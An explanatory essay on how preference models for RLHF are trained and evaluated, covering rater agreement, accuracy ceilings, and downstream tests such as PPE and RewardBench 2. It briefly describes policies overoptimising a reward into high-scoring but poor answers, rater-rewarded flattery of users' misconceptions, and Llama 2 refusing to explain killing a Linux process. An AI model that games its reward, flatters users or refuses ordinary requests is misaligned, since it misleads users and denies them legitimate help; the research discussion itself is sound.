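# How to evaluate preference models beyond accuracy on human preference data

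## What a preference model is and how it is trained and used

A preference model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons, each recording one rater's choice between two responses to the same prompt. Most papers call it a reward model because its scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use the scores to train or steer a language model, called the policy.

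The standard recipe dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, and the RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a pretrained language model to answer questions instead of continuing a text. Then they collect comparisons and train a preference model on them. Last, they have the language model generate many answers, score each one with the preference model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

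Developers train a separate preference model for questions that have no answer key. They can check a sum or run a program, but they have no such test for whether one poem about a goldfish is better than another, an example Lambert gives in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF. He also points out that judging is far easier than writing, so a rater who couldn't produce a good answer can often still recognise one.

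### From a choice to a training pair

Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The rater picks response A, which names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B attributes the color to light, the atmosphere "and stuff".

The rating interface determines what else a rater can express. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, so raters had to favour one response. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous models, let them declare a tie. Some products collect only a thumbs up or down. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) note in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that raters also generally get detailed instructions on which styles or values to favour. A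 recorded choice therefore reflects both the rater's own taste and the employer's guidelines.

Before training, developers usually discard most of this detail and reduce each judgment to a pair of one chosen and one rejected response, so "A is far better" and "A is slightly better" become identical data. For Llama 2, Meta tried to keep the strength of each preference by requiring a larger gap between the two responses' scores when raters felt more strongly. Lambert reports that Meta dropped this approach for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank at larger scale.

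The rater need not be a person, either. For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for preference models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many models of their own, partly on 270,000 pairs in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had made the choices. Lambert's *Lecture 7* dates this practice to the arrival of GPT-4-class models. Earlier models were too unreliable for the job, and the newer ones were faster and cheaper than people. In mathematics, developers can work without a rater by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. So readers can't infer from the name "preference model" whose preferences a model reflects, or whether it reflects any person's.

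### The Bradley-Terry model and the training loss

To build the model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small output layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into one number. At first that number means nothing. Training gives it a meaning through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response:

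P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Each response has a strength, exp(r), and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the rater made. Malik and colleagues average the following quantity over all the comparisons in the training set:

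loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

(Lambert, Gilbert and Zick print the two scores in the opposite order. Minimising that version would train a model to favour the rejected response.)

Suppose the model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the formula puts the probability that a rater prefers A at 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Each comparison changes the two scores in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the other outcome, which is 0.27 if the rater picks A and 0.73 if the rater picks B. Surprising choices therefore change the scores most, and the scores hardly change when the rater picks a response that the model already scores five points higher.

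If we add 10 to both scores, A has 12.0 and B has 11.0. The difference is still 1.0, so the probability and the loss don't change. A developer could add 10 to the scores on this prompt and subtract 3 on every other one, and the loss would still be the same. Only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. If an answer about the sky scores 2.0 and a poem about a goldfish scores 1.0, that doesn't mean the answer is better than the poem, because no rater compared them and the loss doesn't constrain how their scores relate.

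The formula also assumes that each response has one score, the same for everybody, and that the scores give a consistent order, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. According to Lambert, people's preferences depart from these assumptions because they drift during labeling, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and can be circular when the choice is complicated. He treats Bradley-Terry as an approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

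### Held-out accuracy

Before training, developers set some comparisons aside. Held-out accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the preference model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. Random guessing would get 50 percent. In most of their benchmark, Malik and colleagues compare one correct response with three incorrect ones, which lowers the chance level to 25 percent and leaves more room between chance and a strong model's score.

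Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the training loss also depends on the difference between them. A model that scores the two sky answers 2.0 and 1.0 has the same accuracy as one that scores them 1.01 and 1.00, but a different loss. The first model's scores imply that 73 percent of raters would choose A, and the second's imply an almost even split.

### What developers do with the scores

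Best-of-N sampling is the simplest use of a preference model. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues used 16 responses per prompt. This method improves the answers without changing the policy, but each answer takes more computation. A related method, rejection sampling, also fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring responses.

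A preference model's scores are meaningful only for comparing responses to the same prompt, which matters in rejection sampling. A developer can keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt, or pool all the responses and keep those with the highest scores overall. Lambert warns that pooling can favour easy prompts. Pooling also ranks responses to different prompts against each other, which the model was not trained to do.

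RLHF changes the policy. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), has the policy answer a batch of prompts, obtains one score for each complete answer, and shifts the policy's probabilities toward the answers that scored well. It tries to maximise

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's current probability to its original probability. The penalty is included because the score only approximates people's judgment. A policy that moves far from its starting point can learn to produce responses that score high but read badly, a problem called overoptimisation.

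The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises drift. Malik and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs. At that value, the penalty for making a response 1,000 times likelier is about 0.35 points of score, well below the 1.0 that separates the two sky answers. For the policy that maximises the objective exactly, a gap of 1.0 multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by exp(1.0/0.05), or nearly half a billion. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but a preference model that predicts 73 raters in 100 will choose A can still lead a policy to write A almost every time.

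Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers introduced in May 2023, reaches for the same objective without a separate preference model in the training loop. It rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one. Turned around, this equation expresses the score through the policy: the score equals β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the response has become, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula that constant cancels, just as the added 10 did. What is left is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

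loss = log(1 + exp(β × (g_rejected − g_chosen)))

where g is the logarithm of how many times likelier the response is under the policy than under the starting policy.

DPO still needs pairs of responses labeled by which one is better, and either people or a preference model can provide the labels. In the second case, the developer samples several responses from the policy, scores them with the preference model, labels a high scorer as chosen and a low scorer as rejected, and trains the policy on these pairs. Any quirk in the preference model then reaches the policy through the labels.

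### The forms in use in 2026

The scalar model, which outputs only a number, is now one of several approaches. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a paper on automatic grading, discusses it alongside written rubrics and language models that act as judges.

To create a judge, a developer prompts a language model to compare two responses or rate one, often with an explanation before the verdict. The model can be a general chatbot or a specialized model. *RubricBench* (2026) lists specialized models such as Nemotron-GenRM and RM-R1 as generative reward models, separately from scalar ones. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) surveys recent work that uses reinforcement learning to make judges reason in detail before they score. Lambert's lecture notes rank judges below trained scalar models on benchmarks, but judges took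 three of the top five places in Malik and colleagues' 2025 table, so the ordering looks far from settled.

A rubric is a checklist of what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. In the method of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model grades each response against the checklist, and the grade becomes the reward. The paper reports a relative improvement of up to 28 percent over training on simple ratings, measured on health questions from HealthBench. HealthBench itself grades by rubric, so the comparison somewhat favors the method. People can read and dispute a rubric's criteria, but *Many Voices, One Reward* observes that developers typically get the whole rubric from one or a few calls to a language model, under a single "universal evaluator" prompt.

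Developers increasingly do without preference models where a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a test, such as whether the final number in a maths problem is right or whether the code runs correctly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (print edition, July 2026) says the main innovation in post-training is in this method and in reasoning models. It treats RLHF as one component among several, but notes that reasoning models still use large amounts of it. Developers keep using preference models to judge qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity and tact. Outsiders can't easily tell how any one company divides training between the two methods, because the leading developers publish little about their preference data.

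### What "good" can mean

A developer who calls a preference model good may mean that it predicts choices, which held-out accuracy measures. The developer may also mean that training with it produces a policy that does well on benchmarks or in users' votes. Lambert and colleagues describe this downstream performance as the standard the field applies in practice. Lambert calls a preference model's accuracy on benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy", since a model that ranks pairs more accurately does not necessarily train a better policy.

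Evaluators may also want to know whether the model is faithful, meaning its scores represent the preferences of the people concerned, including how strong those preferences are and where people disagree. Suppose 27 people in 100 really do prefer the chatty answer about the sky to answer A. A preference model that scores A higher agrees with most raters, and a policy that always writes A will probably win most votes, but it will never give those 27 people the answer they prefer.

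## What accuracy on human comparisons measures

In most test sets for held-out accuracy, each comparison has one label from one person. Another person, or the same person a few days later, might have chosen the other response. A preference model can therefore be marked wrong on a comparison even when its ranking matches what most people would choose.

### Why accuracy has a ceiling

Suppose a test set has 100 prompts with two responses each, and one rater labels each prompt. Raters would all choose the same response on 40 prompts and would split 70/30 on the other 60. A preference model that always sides with the majority gets the first 40 right and, on average, 42 of the other 60, because 30 percent of those labels come from the minority. Its expected accuracy is 82 percent. No model that sees only the text can beat that on average, since the majority's choice is always the best guess about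 an unknown rater. The highest expected accuracy on a test set like this is therefore the size of the majority, averaged over the prompts.

The same model scores 100 percent if the developer collects many votes per prompt and uses the majority's choice as the label. With a panel of three, it scores about 87 percent, because at least two of the three panelists hold the minority view on about a fifth of the split prompts. An accuracy figure therefore means little without knowing how many people labeled each comparison.

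Two raters picked at random agree on all 40 easy prompts and on 58 percent of the rest (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 75 percent overall. That is lower than 82 percent, so a preference model that learns only the majority view can predict raters better than they predict one another.

The agreement rate doesn't fix the ceiling, though. If raters are unanimous on half the prompts and split evenly on the other half, they agree 75 percent of the time and the ceiling is also 75. If they split 85/15 on every prompt, they still agree about 75 percent of the time, but the ceiling is 85. For an agreement rate a, the ceiling lies somewhere between a and

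(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

provided that raters choose independently and come from the same pool.

### How often people agree

Agreement in the early RLHF papers was modest. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), raters picked the best of four responses. The researchers' own picks matched the raters' 38 percent of the time on sentiment and 46 percent on summaries, where chance is 25 percent. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), raters had only two responses to choose from and agreed with each other 72 percent of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65 percent, for the weakest raters on the hardest pairs, to about 85 percent. Lambert and colleagues (2023) put agreement between people and preference models in this period at roughly 60 to 75 percent.

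The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that raters agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. Its preference models were 72.4 percent accurate on raters from the groups in their training data. The formula gives a ceiling between 73 and 84 percent for those raters. So the models may have been near their limit or more than ten points below it, and we can't tell which from these two numbers.

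Newer agreement rates are not much higher. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for preference models, reports 70 percent for helpfulness and 86 percent for harmlessness. *HREF* (2024) reports about 60 to 74 percent across eleven kinds of task. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people judge pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, and they matched the existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time.

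How often raters agree depends a lot on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a pair even. Two people gave the same verdict 44 percent of the time, but they picked opposite winners only 10 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, one picked a winner and the other called the pair even. Forcing a choice turns many of these near-ties into plain disagreement, and dropping ties makes raters look more decisive than they were.

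People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten of the participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response 68.0 percent of the time overall, 73.9 percent where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better. By the formula above, even a perfect model of each person's preferences would score only about 68 to 80 percent on their choices. The test had only 75 comparisons, so the 68 percent could easily be off by ten points, and somebody should repeat it on a larger scale.

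Some researchers correct accuracy for disagreement between raters. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel planning, reports that its model matched individual raters 60.3 percent of the time, while raters matched each other 71.7 percent of the time. The paper assumes that each comparison has one true answer and that raters miss it at random. Under that assumption, it estimates that a typical rater picks the true answer 83.9 percent of the time and the model 68.9 percent. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption. If 30 travelers in 100 really do prefer the slower itinerary, the correction counts their choices as errors even though they haven't made a mistake.

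Reporting the ceiling next to the accuracy may be better, as *TASTE* (2026) recommends. Its dataset has five raters for each pair of graphic designs, and the majority averages 74.1 percent of the votes. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78 percent on this data as a likely sign that test labels have leaked or are wrong. However, five raters are too few to measure the ceiling well. Even if all five flipped coins, the majority would average 69 percent, not far below the actual 74.1 percent, because one side always gets at least three votes.

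### The 66 percent limit in HUMAINE

The largest of these attempts to predict people's choices comes from Prolific, a company that sells access to paid raters and through which Wu also recruited participants. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a study where people in the UK and US talk to two anonymous chatbots about whatever matters to them, then compare the two on four dimensions, including communication style and trust, and pick an overall winner. By June 2026, 23,707 people had cast 50,769 votes with a clear winner, covering 51 models.

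Prolific trained predictors on what it could measure about each conversation, including length, hedging, flattery and quality scores from a language model. The predictors got about 66 percent of the votes right, and did equally well on raters they had never seen. Prolific then had a language model read both conversations and pick the winner, and also gave it the rater's past reasoning, but accuracy changed by only about a point. When a language model proposed new features to explain the votes, predictions got 1.4 points worse.

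The other 34 percent may reflect a real signal that the predictors can't pick up, or people may be inconsistent. Prolific does not call it noise, and has not yet run the repeat study that could separate the two explanations. The 66 percent is therefore the best result one team's methods achieved, which is a weaker claim than a ceiling computed from how often raters disagree.

Prolific also reports that a single factor explains 65 percent of the variance in people's ratings, and it thinks the match with 66 percent is probably not a coincidence. That argument is weak because a share of variance and a share of correct guesses are different quantities, and random guessing already gets half the votes right.

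### What raters miss and what they reward

A preference model with the highest possible accuracy on human comparisons would reproduce the raters' mistakes along with their preferences. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that success with the same raters "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about".

Factual errors are a good example, because checking facts takes time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, and a different group to rate the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, while getting facts wrong or misrepresenting the prompt lowered it much less.

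Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to make models sound more confident or more cautious, and checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. The crowdworkers underestimated factual errors, especially when the answer sounded confident. The crowdworkers also found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and claimed less. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68 across the outputs. The researchers can't say whether one causes the other, and they admit that their own checks are not strictly unbiased.

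Raters reward flattery as well, though how much is disputed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF using 23 features, such as whether a response is truthful or matches the user's beliefs, then fitted a simple statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters rewarded truthfulness too. The simple model reached 71.3 percent accuracy, against about 72 percent for a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Accuracy barely distinguishes the two models and does not show what the larger one responds to.

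The same researchers showed crowdworkers, who had no internet access, a persuasive answer that endorsed a user's misconception and another that corrected it. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. Vanity can't explain their errors, since they weren't the users who held the misconception, and more likely they didn't know the answer.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate flattery from agreement with a user who is right. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5 percent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters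 in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

When users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference depends partly on who judges and what they think their task is. The datasets also contain different prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of these two factors.

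Prolific views raters more favorably. It counted the votes in which the more effective answer won without relying on length or flattery, and those in which a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering. The first group was 2.49 times as large as the second. Prolific's other figures imply that only about a quarter of votes fall into either group, so the ratio doesn't describe most of the data. A language model scored the answers for effectiveness and flattery. Prolific also has a commercial interest in the finding that ordinary raters judge well.

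Its estimates for single features are more informative. The table gives odds ratios for winning when a response has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Feature | All votes pooled | Controlling for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In an otherwise even contest, the pooled figure of 1.33 would give the more flattering response a 57 percent chance of winning, and 1.12 would give it 53 percent. The drop makes more sense if the models that flattered more also tended to win for other reasons. Prolific attributes it to weak models that happen to flatter, but weak models lose, which should lower the pooled figure. Either way, a preference model is given the text of a response but not the identity of the model that wrote it, so it can learn the larger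 effect from pooled votes. Longer responses were not more likely to win in these conversations, and well-hedged answers did slightly worse than confident ones, which fits what Hosking and colleagues found.

### From a recorded choice to a preference

Even a well-informed choice may not reflect a preference. Lambert and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 distinction between choice, which they paraphrase as "what do I want?", and preference, which they paraphrase as "is X better than Y?" A rater may pick the chatty answer about the sky because it is easier to read, yet think the other one is better. In about 17 percent of HUMAINE's votes, people picked a winner that they had placed behind its rival on at least one of the four dimensions, a trade-off that a single label per pair does not record.

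Instructions change which question raters are answering. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater who followed both sets of instructions could choose differently on the same pair. Other people had written many of the prompts, so the raters also had to guess what those people wanted.

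The wording of the task affects agreement too. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 61.65 percent of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety when they judged the two separately. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark with images as well as text, raised the rate at which raters' comparisons did not conflict from 63 to 75 percent by rewriting its instructions over several pilot rounds. A developer can therefore raise the accuracy ceiling by giving raters more precise instructions, though the labels may then reflect those instructions more and the raters' own taste less.

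Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues do something similar on purpose in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In their title, a "preference model" is a formula for how people choose, as Bradley-Terry is for text. Participants learned a delivery game in which each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50. They then compared short paths through the map. Under one formula, people prefer the path that collects more points. Under another, called regret, they prefer the path closer to the best possible decisions. The two can conflict because a path can collect coins while leading away from the goal.

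The researchers tried to move people toward each formula in three ways:

- They displayed the numbers that the formula uses, with about 40 people per group. Choices moved significantly toward whichever formula they displayed.
- They trained ten people per group to calculate those numbers. This also worked for both formulas, but training in regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because it tired people out.
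- They reworded the question, with nine people per group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly toward counting points. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how well regret fitted.

In most of these experiments, the scoring rules an algorithm learned from the influenced choices led to better play. That is a fair test in the game because the researchers had taught everyone the true point values, but nobody has a list of true values for chatbot answers. If a new interface makes raters easier to predict, they may be expressing their preferences more clearly or they may have adopted the developer's formula, and accuracy goes up either way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat labels as answers to a survey and cite earlier work in which people changed their answers because they believed an AI would learn from them.

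On some trials, Wu showed participants the response they had rejected as if they had picked it, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected text. Wu concludes that people construct preferences while answering. But someone can choose for good reasons and forget the choice a minute later, so the test–retest figures are better evidence that choices themselves are unstable. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues still considered the effect of long labeling sessions on a rater's taste an open question.

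### What accuracy is good for

Measuring accuracy takes little computation once the labels exist, because the preference model scores each response only once. Anyone with the same comparisons can repeat the calculation. It also exposes a useless model before anyone trains a policy with it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested existing preference models on people's choices between answers that used their personal details and answers that didn't. On comparisons where people had a strong preference, these models averaged 58.8 percent accuracy, close to the score from always picking the more popular type of answer. A model built for the task reached 72.8 percent.

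Comparing two preference models on the same test set avoids much of the trouble with ceilings, since the same ceiling applies to both. The test set still has to be large enough, because with 1,000 comparisons and accuracy around 75 percent, chance alone can move a score by nearly three points either way. Developers can hold out raters as well as comparisons. For InstructGPT, OpenAI split its raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4 percent for raters in the training groups and 69.6 percent for those held out, so most of what the models had learned carried over to other raters the company had hired.

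Accuracy is much less sensitive to damage that leaves the order of the scores intact. Wu trained preference models on HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. With 10 percent of pairs swapped, accuracy fell by 0.9 points. With 30 percent swapped, the smaller of the two models still scored above 61 percent, although the average gap between its scores had already halved with 16 percent swapped. The sky example shows why. If 73 of 100 raters choose answer A and we swap 30 percent of the labels, 59 percent of the labels still favor A. The model should still rank A first, but the gap it learns shrinks from 1.0 to about 0.37.

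## Why developers judge preference models by downstream performance

Because accuracy has weaknesses, many developers instead judge a preference model by its downstream performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that, since the model's scores serve as a training signal, "in principle, only the downstream LLM performance matters". Lambert, Gilbert and Zick had already criticised this standard in 2023.

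The case for judging preference models by downstream performance is strong because users see only the policy's answers. A preference model that ranks pairs well but trains a bad assistant is of little use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for preference models that adapt to individual users, makes the same point about models that do well on fixed pairs but fail to guide a policy.

Nobody can check a preference model's scores against people's true preferences, because nobody can observe those preferences. Researchers only have recorded choices, which shift with the wording of the question and the patience of the rater. Developers may therefore reasonably prefer to measure an outcome they can observe, such as whether users vote for the new policy over the old one.

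Training a policy also tests the preference model on responses that no fixed set of comparisons includes. If the preference model overrates bulleted lists, the policy will write more and more of them, and users will notice. A test set made before training may contain too few such responses to reveal the problem.

Testing preference models by downstream performance is expensive because every test requires a full training run and then an evaluation of the new policy. Most researchers therefore still score preference models on benchmarks and hope that the scores predict what training would produce.

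### Objective mismatch

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) explain why that hope can fail. They call the problem objective mismatch, which occurs when developers train a component on one objective and then judge it by another. The term comes from robotics and control, where a system learns a dynamics model, which predicts the result of each action, and then uses the predictions to choose actions. A dynamics model could predict an arm's free movement to the millimetre but be wrong about the moment the gripper touches a cup. The robot would then keep dropping cups even though the model's average error was low.

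Researchers have since raised the same concern about the simulated people used to train robots. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) points out that existing tests measure how closely these simulations resemble real behaviour, but that nobody has established whether the resemblance helps a robot learn.

RLHF has three objectives that can diverge. Developers train the preference model to agree with raters, train the policy to raise the preference model's score, and evaluate the policy with benchmarks or votes. Each stage can succeed by its own measure while the product is poor, but Lambert and Calandra observe that engineers commonly assume a policy is improving as long as its score is rising. Their example of the problem is Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program.

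*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that preference models with similar benchmark scores can have very different effects in training. The researchers compared two language models that act as judges, the general-purpose Qwen3-14B and the specialized RRM-32B, which scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. They then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

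Lai and colleagues blame RRM-32B's reasoning. When it picked the right response on one benchmark, its explanation missed the real reason 59 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. Another language model assessed the explanations. The policy was also from the Qwen3 family, like the better judge, which may have helped.

Developers with enough computing power can choose a preference model by running RLHF with each candidate and comparing the resulting policies. Nvidia did this for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) with preference models of several sizes. The largest led to the best results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, while the one with 7 billion parameters tended to push the policy toward longer answers. Preference models that scored higher on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for such models, usually produced better policies, but not always.

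### The PPE experiment

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), to predict a preference model's downstream performance without the expense of training a language model with it. To validate the benchmark, they ran that training nine times and measured the resulting models' performance.

The researchers picked nine popular preference models, all with high scores on RewardBench. Every training run started from the same policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from Chatbot Arena, and 1,000 came from maths and general-knowledge benchmarks. Each preference model scored all 128,000 responses. For each model, the researchers paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with one from a randomly drawn lower rank, using the same drawn ranks for all nine models. They then trained one policy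 with DPO on each model's set of pairs.

For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these policies without knowing which was which. The pool also included three unmodified Llama models, one of them the starting policy. Visitors cast 12,190 votes, so each model took part in about 2,000 comparisons. The starting policy had an Arena score of 1178, and the table shows how each trained policy's score differs from that. Every score has a margin of error of roughly ten points.

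| Preference model used in training | Points above or below the starting policy |
|---|---|
| Athene 70B | +38 |
| Athene 8B | +31 |
| InternLM2 7B | +26 |
| OffsetBias 8B | +22 |
| ArmoRM 8B | +11 |
| Skywork 8B (built on Llama) | −2 |
| Skywork 27B (built on Gemma) | −5 |
| InternLM2 20B | −5 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | −6 |

The differences are small. The best policy led the starting policy by 38 points on Chatbot Arena's scale, which means people would choose it about 55 percent of the time. Four policies clearly beat the starting policy and a fifth probably did. The other four scored just below it, well within the margin of error, so four of the nine well-regarded preference models made no difference that voters could detect. Larger preference models did not reliably do better. The one with 340 billion parameters came last, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model beat the 20-billion-parameter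 version by 31 points.

Frick and colleagues then looked for cheap measurements that would have predicted these scores. They used 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of responses from 20 chatbots, and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single model, some right and some wrong. They report a 77 percent correlation between their evaluations and downstream performance. The best predictor was accuracy on the human votes, which supports using a form of held-out accuracy even though the paper says only downstream performance matters.

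Other measurements were much worse at predicting downstream performance. One compared each preference model's ranking of the 20 chatbots with the voters' ranking, and its results had almost no relation to downstream performance. Frick and colleagues suspect that this measurement is too coarse. A preference model could rank the chatbots correctly overall and still choose badly between two responses to the same prompt, which is the choice that DPO learns from.

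Predictions of downstream performance improved when the researchers gave more weight to a preference model's weakest categories, such as coding or hard prompts, than to its average. The correlation for accuracy then peaked at 0.80. Suppose one preference model is 70 percent accurate in three categories, and another is 80 percent accurate in two and 50 percent in the third. Their averages are the same, but the second does no better than chance in one category, and a policy can learn bad behavior there. Frick and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a policy can exploit any weak area during training.

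With only nine policies, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried 49 combinations of measurement and category on the human votes alone, and the highest of 49 correlations will usually overstate the true one. The accuracy test, most of the training prompts and the final evaluation all came from Chatbot Arena, which gives accuracy on its votes a further advantage. Four of the researchers also helped develop Athene, whose preference models took the top two places, though blind voting leaves little room for favouritism.

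### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

PPE found that higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies among these nine preference models. ArmoRM, which ranked first in the original RewardBench paper, came fifth.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built RewardBench to examine preference models directly, including the values embedded in them. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* notes that chatbot evaluations based on votes or language-model judges "only indirectly evaluate the reward model". Raters disagreed in existing test sets of human choices, which limited how accurate a model could be on them. The researchers therefore assembled 2,985 prompts where one response was better for a reason they could verify, such as a bug in the other response's code.

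The negative correlation doesn't make RewardBench worthless, because Frick and colleagues deliberately picked high scorers, and within a narrow range of scores, small chance variations can easily outweigh real differences. Developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and its successor matched less closely for outside developers' models than for models Malik's team had trained, which they read as a possible sign of such tuning.

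RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. Most prompts set one right response against three wrong ones, which the researchers found or made differently in each area:

- For factual questions, some came from models told to slip in subtle errors, and two language models had to agree on which responses were accurate.
- For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", a program checked each response.
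- For maths, they took the most common answer among several models as correct, then checked every example by hand.
- For safety, the wrong responses usually comply with a request that the model should refuse.
- For focus, the wrong responses answer a slightly different question.

The final score is an unweighted average over the areas, so the 160 prompts about precise instructions count as much as the 495 about focus. Leading models score 20 or more points lower than on the original benchmark.

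Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict downstream performance by using 113 preference models for best-of-16 sampling. The responses came from an 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and the prompts came from seven benchmarks covering maths, code, factual recall, instructions and chat. The preference models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average grade of the responses they picked. Scores on RewardBench 2's factual questions were the best predictor, and scores on its maths questions predicted results in maths and coding especially well.

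That figure depends on the preference models and the policy used in the test. The 113 preference models ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get than with PPE's nine good ones. The policy was fairly weak. Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies, but too many of the 16 responses were then correct, so the choice of preference model made less difference. The benchmark will probably predict downstream performance less well for a developer with a strong policy.

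### Seventeen reinforcement learning runs

The benchmark was much less predictive of performance after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu policy with PPO 17 times, using a different preference model each time, and averaged each resulting policy's scores over nine benchmarks. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3.

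| Preference models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, trained on familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
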